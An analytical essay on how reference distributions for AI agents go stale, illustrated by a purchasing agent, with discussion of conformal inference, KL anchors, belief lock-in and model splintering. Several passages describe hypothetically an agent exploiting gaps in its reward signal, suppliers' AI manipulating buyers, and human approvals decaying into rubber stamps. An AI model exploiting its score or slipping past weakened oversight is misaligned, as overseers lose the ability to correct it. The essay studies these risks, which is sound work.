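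The researchers tested this on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai between 2008 and 2023. With a price model trained on the latest 16 weeks, the adaptive window missed the 90% target by 3.1 percentage points on average. Using all past weeks missed by 6.2 points, and using only the latest week missed by 6.3. A fixed 16-week window did slightly better than the adaptive one, at 3.0 points, but nobody could have known beforehand that 16 weeks was the right length.

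Even the best window leaves more error as change speeds up. If the world drifts by Δ per period and each period adds one record, Han and colleagues find that the best window's length is roughly proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the remaining error to Δ^(1/3). If the drift quadruples, the best window becomes 2.5 times shorter and the error 1.6 times larger. The method also doesn't distinguish records by who produced them. If most of the recent entries in the purchasing log are drafts that buyers approved with a click, those drafts will make up a larger share of a shorter window.

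### Correcting the reference from its mistakes

Another approach is to let recent errors adjust how cautious the system is. Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It sets the size of the set by looking at how far the model's past guesses were off, which works only if new cases resemble old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove that assumption with a simple rule:

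α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ[α − err(t)]

Here α is the miss rate the designer wants, α(t) is the target rate used at step t, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how much each outcome changes α(t). With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, while a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over a long enough period the system misses 10% of the time, no matter how the world changes.

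The purchasing agent could use this rule to predict which responses a human buyer might choose, and act alone only when its own choice is among them. To apply the rule, the company has to ask a buyer what they would have done, because a purchase the agent makes alone reveals nothing about the buyer's choice. Answers may also come late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that a forecast about an outcome τ steps ahead cannot be corrected for τ steps, so every adjustment responds to an old mistake. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that a system may not have room to track every prediction awaiting an answer, in which case it loses some of the feedback.

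The guarantee is also weak until the company has made many purchases. With these settings, Gibbs and Candès' bound on the gap between the actual miss rate and 10% is about 181/T after T steps. The company would need about 18,100 purchases to bring the bound down to one percentage point, which would take 36 years at 500 comparable purchases a year. A γ of 0.05 would cut the required purchases to 1,900, but the sets would swing between very large and very small. Gibbs and Candès find that a larger γ works better when the world shifts more, so the designer would have to accept some of that instability during rapid change.

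Even when the average error rate is right, the errors can cluster. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that guaranteeing the right rate at each moment requires assumptions about the data. Suppose the agent's sets contain the buyer's choice for 900 purchases in a row, then miss it for the next 100, all from a new kind of supplier. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%. The rule may have contributed to the misses, because 900 successes raise α(t) from 10% to 55%, which shrinks the sets just before the new suppliers arrive.

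### A fixed outer limit

A designer can combine a moving reference with a fixed one by penalising the agent for its distance from both. Let β₁ be the weight on the latest copy of the agent and β₂ the weight on the original base policy. If each round runs to its best policy, repeated resets bring the agent closer and closer to

π(a) ∝ ρ₀(a) exp[r(a)/β₂]

where ρ₀ is the original. This is the policy that the outer penalty would have produced alone. The inner penalty affects how quickly the agent gets there but not where it ends up. In the payment example, with both weights at 0.1, the agent never pays in advance more than 7% of the time, however often the company resets the inner reference.

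Elastic Reset, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, is closely related. It keeps a running average of the agent's parameters. At regular intervals, it replaces the agent's parameters with this average and starts a new average from the original model. Each reset therefore pulls the agent part of the way back towards the original model.

The outer reference also goes stale. Suppose the outer limit is a divergence of 8, which allows a shift of four standard deviations, and the right way to buy compressors moves by one standard deviation a year. From the fifth year on, the limit rules out the right way to buy them. A looser limit would delay this but would also allow more drift in the wrong direction.

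It helps to set separate limits for different kinds of action. The company could permanently hold the agent to the buyers' old habit of never sending money to an unverified account, and use a moving reference for haggling and delivery dates. This requires the company to predict which habits will stay sensible, and it could predict wrongly. In 2022, asking for 5% off would probably have looked like a safe habit to make permanent.

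### Approval and human records

People could approve each new reference before it takes effect. They are well placed to tell whether a change in the agent's behaviour reflects a change in the market or a flaw in the score, which no measure of divergence can do. But their judgement depends on which versions they see. In the payment example, a reviewer who saw only the last two versions would see advance payments rise from 80% to 97% and might reasonably conclude that the agent had always worked roughly like this, while one who also saw the buyers' original rate of 1% would ask more questions.

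Reviewers can also run tests. Behdin and colleagues report that the ride-hailing company Lyft tested a self-updating matching system before releasing it everywhere. Lyft used switchback experiments, which alternate between the old policy and the new one in live use. The purchasing company could alternate between two references in the same way. This would catch effects that appear at once, such as late deliveries. It would probably miss suppliers learning that the agent always asks for a discount, since they learn this over months and don't forget it each time the company switches back.

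All this depends on having records of what people would choose. The company can't get them from its recent log, which mixes buyers' own decisions with drafts they approved, but it could randomly assign some purchases to buyers working without the assistant and label those records. The original records are also worth keeping, because rare cases disappear fastest when old human data is replaced entirely.

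The labelled records would be current and of known origin, but there would be few of them. If the company reserves 5% of its 500 yearly purchases, it gets 25 human decisions a year. A precaution that buyers take once in a hundred purchases has a 78% chance of not appearing among them. Reserving more would take more staff time, and buyers who rarely work unaided may lose the skill that made their decisions worth recording. The records would also describe how people buy without assistance in a market that other companies' agents have already changed. They would be useful for judging what people want, but may be a poor guide to what a good assisted buyer would do.

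### Should the agent keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating deployment as the end of training, because the agent will keep meeting situations its policy doesn't suit and people will change the goals they set for it. If the agent still receives a reward after deployment, they think it should keep learning from it and decide for itself when and how to update. They disagree that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it thoroughly. They argue that it doesn't stay safe, since its performance declines until somebody intervenes, and both the decline and the intervention carry risks.

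They can cite impressive results. After Cursor Tab began learning this way, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and increased annual revenue by more than $30 million. Behdin and colleagues also want developers to monitor such systems constantly and keep a fallback policy ready.

This argument covers only deployments that have a reward people can trust, which leaves out much of what a reference is for. Designers keep an agent near past behaviour because the reward omits things they care about. Acceptance rates and revenue measure only the part they managed to specify. An agent that learns from those measures every two hours instead of every six months gets no more information about the rest, but it gets more chances to exploit the omission.

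The speed of feedback also matters. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion in a second, but a fraudulent purchase might take three months to discover. An agent that updated every two hours would by then have gone through about a thousand versions, each trained on data in which the purchase looked like a bargain. Continual learning is much easier to defend for delivery times, which the company learns quickly and suppliers can't easily fake.

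The argument for a fixed anchor also depends on the world changing little while the anchor is in use. *What Broke & Why* is about training runs of a few hundred steps, which are short enough for the base model to remain a sensible standard. Over several years of deployment, the problem Cha and Cho describe is likely to grow, as more of the responses people want become improbable under the old model.

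The two positions are compatible up to a point, because one is about the agent and the other is about what restrains it. The purchasing agent could learn from prices and deliveries every day, while its reference changed only after people had reviewed new evidence about what buyers would accept. But between reviews, the agent's divergence from the reference would rise both when it adapted well to new suppliers and when it found new ways to exploit its score. The penalty would discourage both, and the company couldn't tell from the size of the penalty which was happening.

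## What counts as familiar when people's own beliefs and concepts are changing?

Anyone who updates a reference by asking people relies on those people's judgment. When the refrigeration company asks its buyers whether a new way of dealing with suppliers is acceptable, it assumes that they aren't just repeating what its AI assistant told them, and that they understand the new situation well enough to judge it. Both assumptions may be false for buyers who have worked with the assistant for two years in a changing market.

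### Old evidence that keeps coming back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models and their users form a feedback loop. Developers train a model on what people write and prefer, the model passes those views on to its users, and developers train the next model on what the users write afterwards. People treat the model as an independent source, and developers treat people's preferences as independent of the model, so both can mistake repetition of earlier views for new support. The paper warns that this loop could end in lock-in, in which one belief dominates, alternatives fade, and new evidence hardly shifts the belief even if it is false.

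They first describe the loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate a fixed quantity, such as how often a new compressor fails. People take their own noisy measurements and combine them with the AI's published estimate, while the AI combines the estimates of all the people. The AI discounts each person's stated confidence by a factor λ₁, and each person discounts the AI's by a factor λ₂. One trip around the loop then multiplies the weight of old evidence by

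(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

The group is certain to settle on a wrong value if this number is above 1, and converges to the truth otherwise.

Suppose the assistant counts the views of 100 buyers at 10% of their stated weight, and each buyer counts the assistant's at 5%. Each round trip between the assistant and the buyers then multiplies a measurement's weight by 0.5 (100 × 0.10 × 0.05). The measurement counts once at first, then adds half its original weight, then a quarter, and its total never exceeds twice the original. New measurements can still correct the group. If the buyers come to trust the assistant four times as much, the multiplier is 2. After ten round trips, a measurement from the first day has about a thousand times its original weight, while today's measurement counts once.

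The group may be only slightly wrong, because it settles near an average of its early measurements, and 100 people's early measurements could be quite accurate. The theorem also assumes that the true value never changes. If the failure rate doubled a year later, the same arithmetic would keep the group near the old rate, whatever the new measurements showed. The people the company consults to update its reference would then be out of date too.

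With 100 people, both discount factors need only be above 10% to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight than they would give a friend. The formula doesn't account for this tendency, for people checking facts, or for models acquiring some of their abilities from sources other than human opinion.

To see how beliefs expressed in ordinary language might shift, the researchers used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. Their initial opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model. They believed it was an expert, but it had formed its beliefs by summarising theirs. Another model rated each opinion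 from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions had started in two camps, with an average near 0.5.

The simulated people had instructions to consult the authority and to trust it to a specified degree, and they received no new evidence about the topic. One model also played every part, so its biases may have determined which end of the scale the group reached. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but real users can ignore a chatbot, talk to one another and notice when it is wrong.

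### What users wrote when GPT changed

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, from broad subjects to specific ideas. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

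Their measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree holds T concepts and that branch holds T(u,v), then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / T(u,v)) / log T

Suppose every pair of concepts in a tree of 10,000 shares a branch of 100. The ratio is 100 and the diversity is 0.5. The diversity would be 1 if the concepts had nothing in common beyond the root, and 0 if they were all identical.

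If the loop exists, a new version of GPT trained on newer human data should make users' messages less varied. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden bend in the diversity trend on the dates when the website switched versions. Most other influences change gradually and shouldn't cause a bend on exactly those dates. By the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. The result was fairly consistent across other measures for two of the switches, but for the third, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall and one pointed upwards.

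Users may have changed along with the versions, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, adjusting for language, time and how long each person had used the site. After version switches, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A new version differs from the old one in more than the age of its training data. If it writes better computer code or refuses more political requests, people may bring it different questions even though it has learned nothing from them. The analysis by date cannot separate these explanations or rule out the effect of some other event around the same time, and with three switches, one coincidence would matter a lot. The GPT-4 data also have a gap of about four months. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the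 drops occurred, and they suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

The questions people ask a chatbot are also only indirect evidence of what they believe. Someone who stops asking it about religion may have the same religious views as before. A loss of diversity can also be an improvement. Buyers who all learn from an assistant that a certain valve is faulty will agree more about the valve and judge it more accurately.

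The strongest contrary result comes from the same data, in which the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes, or that different kinds of work moved between the two models. However, a measure based on how deep the concepts lie in the tree showed a fall for the GPT-3.5-turbo group too.

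For the refrigeration company, even a modest shared influence would limit what it can learn by consulting more people. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their opinions is as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reviewers are worth about nine independent reviewers, and a thousand are worth about ten. The company could ask buyers to write down their view before they see the assistant's, which would help with today's decision. It wouldn't remove what they had absorbed from the assistant over the previous two years.

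### Are writing and ideas becoming more alike?

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a wider range of evidence and concludes that language models are narrowing how people write and may narrow how they think. One cause is that models that predict the next word favour common continuations over rare ones, and further training on human preferences makes the models more helpful but less varied in style. Millions of people then get similar suggestions from the same few models.

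According to the review, college essays written by language models mostly resemble those of affluent applicants, and they vary less within each group of applicants than human essays do. Style has also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Readers find it harder to infer a writer's personality or background from text written with a model's help. The effect may reach people who never use AI, because people tend to match the tone of whoever they are writing to.

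A reference made of such text would poorly show how groups of people differ. Asking a model to speak for different groups doesn't fully restore the differences. Sourati and colleagues report that models prompted this way often reproduce a group's average opinion without its spread, and sometimes reproduce outsiders' stereotypes of the group. In the purchasing log, the same polite reply might replace what the cautious buyer and the bold one would each have written.

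The evidence of convergence is stronger for style than for thought. Two people can send nearly identical emails and still disagree about which supplier to use. Some of the findings described earlier also count against convergence. On Freelancer.com, the spread of cover-letter scores widened after ChatGPT's release, and Bekkerman and colleagues found few breaks in the range of topics that scientific papers cover. Research on social media is a reason to avoid quick conclusions. Researchers have studied whether recommendation systems trap people among similar opinions for more than a decade, and Qiu and colleagues note that reviews of that work still haven't reached a definite answer.

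Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Suppose ten buyers each know a different way to negotiate, and an assistant teaches them all the same three methods, after which they use only those. A study of individual buyers would find that variety rose from one method to three, while a study of the whole company would find that it fell from ten to three. A reference distribution depends on the company's total, because methods that no buyer still uses will soon be missing from recent records.

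### Can people judge situations their values never met?

Even a buyer whom no AI had influenced might judge badly in a strange enough situation. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai notes that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that attackers can construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems.

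On this view, an AI that sincerely tries to help could still do damage. It could give people new powers so quickly that their moral ideas can't keep up, and their value judgments might then be essentially random. While searching for what people like most, it might find something that exploits a weakness in their motivation, such as a far more addictive video game. Or it might produce a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

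Other people's AI systems could do such things on purpose, and Dai thinks manipulation is easier than defending against it. A manipulator can measure success by checking whether the target starts to behave as intended. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. A supplier's agent could try a hundred descriptions of the same compressor and count the orders each one brings in. The refrigeration company can't just block the most persuasive descriptions, since some may persuade because the compressor is good.

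Dai also imagines a player who discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Gut feelings formed in ordinary life may be unreliable here, and always leaving the game running isn't safe either, because it could use resources that might do more good elsewhere. An agent could survey people and store their answers as a reference, but the answers might depend on how the question was worded.

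The comparison with adversarial examples may exaggerate how fragile human judgment is. Human life has changed enormously in 100,000 years, yet people still avoid pain and injury, although the danger now often comes from cars. Deliberate reasoning has also served people well in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they classified correctly.

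Dai grants that people have a safeguard, since gut feeling and deliberate reasoning can check each other and people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already wanted. Dai suggests that Nazism and cults exploited such failures with only human persuaders, and doubts that the safeguard would hold against a much more powerful one.

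The history is weaker support than it first appears, because people today judge past adaptation by the values it produced. Someone from an earlier century might see the same changes as a moral collapse. People also often had generations to make and correct mistakes during earlier upheavals. If people need decades to form sound views about AI suppliers, those views will come too late for reviewers who have six months to approve a new reference.

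One of Dai's proposals is to have an AI learn what idealised people would want, meaning people kept in a safe and familiar environment where nobody can manipulate them. The AI would treat real people's preferences as evidence of this until the two began to diverge. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that the problems were real but thought people with a stake in the outcome were often more trustworthy than people reasoning from afar. People sheltered from change could themselves become a stale reference. In discussion with Dai, Shah withdrew the objection after learning that the idealised people could choose new experiences once they were ready. Shah still hoped for a simpler approach, training the people who supervise AI to be more cautious and humble.

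The refrigeration company could try both ideas on a small scale. It could show a few buyers the new kinds of offer one at a time, without deadlines or sales messages, and let them discuss each one before deciding. Their judgments would probably be better than those of a buyer with forty seconds left. But the suppliers would keep changing in the meantime, so these judgments would come late.

### When one concept becomes several

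People may also disagree because a word they have always used no longer refers to one thing. Stuart Armstrong, Levinstein's co-author on low-impact AI, calls this model splintering. A concept that worked well in a simple model of the world splits into several when a better model replaces it.

Armstrong illustrates it with an imaginary factory that sorts "rubes" from "bleggs". Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. Suppose the designer rewards a robot for each rube it finds. With each feature scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, the robot could have learned any rule of the form

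α(red) + β(smooth) + γ(cube) + δ(dark), where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Every such rule gives each rube 1 and each blegg 0, so no amount of data from the factory can distinguish the rules. Then a furry red cube arrives that doesn't glow. The rule gives it α + γ + δ, which equals 1 − β, and the old data contain no information about β. Two rules that both fit the records perfectly can therefore disagree completely about this object, with one giving it 1 and the other 0.

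A reward splinters, in Armstrong's sense, when several natural ways of carrying it over to the better model give different results. The definition is limited to natural ways because someone could always invent a perverse rule, such as counting every rube except one particular cube. Deciding which rules are simple enough to qualify as natural still takes some judgment.

Honour is a more familiar case. The word has covered reputation, chastity, revenge, keeping promises and personal integrity. In societies where these mostly went together, people could feel that honour was one definite thing. If Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, it would eventually have had to choose among these meanings. Armstrong expects the parts of happiness to separate in the same way. A happy person today usually has friends, health, interesting thoughts and a continuous sense of self, and nobody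 has had to decide which of these happiness requires.

When the refrigeration company's buyers talked about a "reliable supplier" in 2020, they meant a firm that had delivered on time, had a salesperson who kept promises, and would be embarrassed to let a customer down. These qualities usually came together, so we can't tell from the log which of them the buyers cared about. In 2026 a firm with a perfect delivery record may have replaced its negotiating software last week. More records from 2020 wouldn't settle whether that firm is still a reliable supplier, just as more ordinary rubes wouldn't settle what to do with the furry one.

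Asking the buyers might not settle it either. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people hold but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More feedback helps with the first kind, but the second requires people to make a choice, and an agent would give that choice too much authority if it recorded it as a discovery about what they had always meant. Armstrong therefore suggests that an AI should ask people or act conservatively when splintering occurs. A quantilizer's q, by contrast, doesn't indicate when more caution is needed.

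Armstrong also recommends checking a concept against the situation in which people first taught it, rather than against its latest revision. Suppose every red object in training was a cube, and a designer first extends the rule to a wider world while tracking only colour. The designer will settle on counting red objects, and that will still look like the natural reading when shape is added later. Starting again from the original training would show that "red" and "cube" were equally good candidates. The purchasing company could make the same mistake by redefining reliability in 2023 as on-time delivery and then treating that definition as settled.

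A commenter objected that splintering is not the same as meeting a new situation. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which has learned to tell them apart by colour, will mislabel a white cat even though none of its concepts has changed. On this view, a new situation happens to the system, whereas splintering occurs when the system revises its own model. Designers might therefore guard against new situations by monitoring or controlling the surroundings, and against splintering by restricting how the system revises its concepts.

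Armstrong replied that lessons from one problem may apply to the other, and the commenter agreed that the remedies could be much the same once something had gone wrong. The distinction is still useful for a stale reference. The purchasing agent could classify its first supplier with no human staff as "reliable" because of its delivery record, without detecting any problem with the concept. Conversely, if the buyers learned that software had secretly written some of the quotes from 2021, they might revise what they meant by a reliable supplier without meeting any new situation, which would change the meaning of old log entries. The commenter also warned against expecting measures of uncertainty to catch every dangerous case.

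### Common, useful or approved

"Familiar" can mean at least three things. Conduct may be statistically common, as asking for 5% off was in the purchasing log. It may play a known role, serving a purpose people already understand even if its form is new, as an electronic signature serves the purpose of a written one. Or people may have reached it by a known procedure, such as a review or the consent of those affected. A KL penalty or a quantilizer measures only whether conduct is common. The table shows how conduct can be familiar in one sense but not another as the purchasing agent's world changes.

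| What changes | Common in the log? | Known role? | Known procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier offers 3% off for rival bids, expiring in forty seconds | No | Yes, buying confidential information | Only if someone can approve it in time |
| Suppliers open at $108 because the agent always asks for 5% off | Yes | No, the request no longer lowers the price | Yes, if buyers approve each request |
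| Buyers approve AI drafts with one click | Yes, in recent records | Doubtful, approval may no longer check anything | In form |
| "Reliable supplier" comes to mean several things | Depends on the meaning chosen | Depends on the meaning chosen | Yes, people can choose a meaning |
| The assistant changes buyers' views of a fair deal | Yes, once the log catches up | Depends on whose purposes count | In form, but consent is less independent |

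Checking whether an action serves a known role handles some cases that counting past actions gets wrong. Every buyer knows what it means to sell a competitor's confidential prices, and can refuse such an offer without a precedent. The same test catches the request for 5% off, if the company asks what the request was meant to achieve and whether it still does. It also allows useful new actions, even ones with zero probability in the old log. For example, if buyers used to phone a bank before paying a new supplier, a secure digital check of the account could serve the same role.

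The drawback is that somebody has to say what role each habit plays, which brings back part of the work of listing what people care about. A phone call to a supplier's bank might confirm the account number, slow down a hasty payment, or leave a record in case of a dispute. A digital check that takes a tenth of a second would do only some of this, so the designer has to decide which of these functions to keep.

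A procedure avoids much of this work and holds up best of the three against new kinds of conduct, because people can apply it to conduct that nobody has described in advance. If two buyers must approve any new kind of contract, the rule covers contracts that didn't exist when the company wrote it. If people have come to mean different things by "reliable," the buyers can also use the procedure to choose openly what the word will mean from now on and record that they chose it.

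This procedure is also the one most exposed to changes in people. It works only if the buyers who approve a contract have time to read it, understand what it will do, and haven't taken their opinion from the system they are meant to check. All of these conditions can fail while the procedure looks the same. Consent can also come to mean more than one thing. If the supplier's software accepts a contract at three in the morning, has the supplier agreed to that contract, or only to be bound by whatever its software accepts?

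The company can measure part of this decay by mixing deliberately bad drafts in with the ordinary ones. Suppose buyers rejected 18 of 20 such drafts when the assistant was new and reject only 7 of 20 two years later. The log would still show a named employee approving each of the other drafts, but the company would know that the approvals had lost most of their value. But it can only plant mistakes that somebody already knows how to recognise, so the test measures the buyers' attention better than their judgment about something new.
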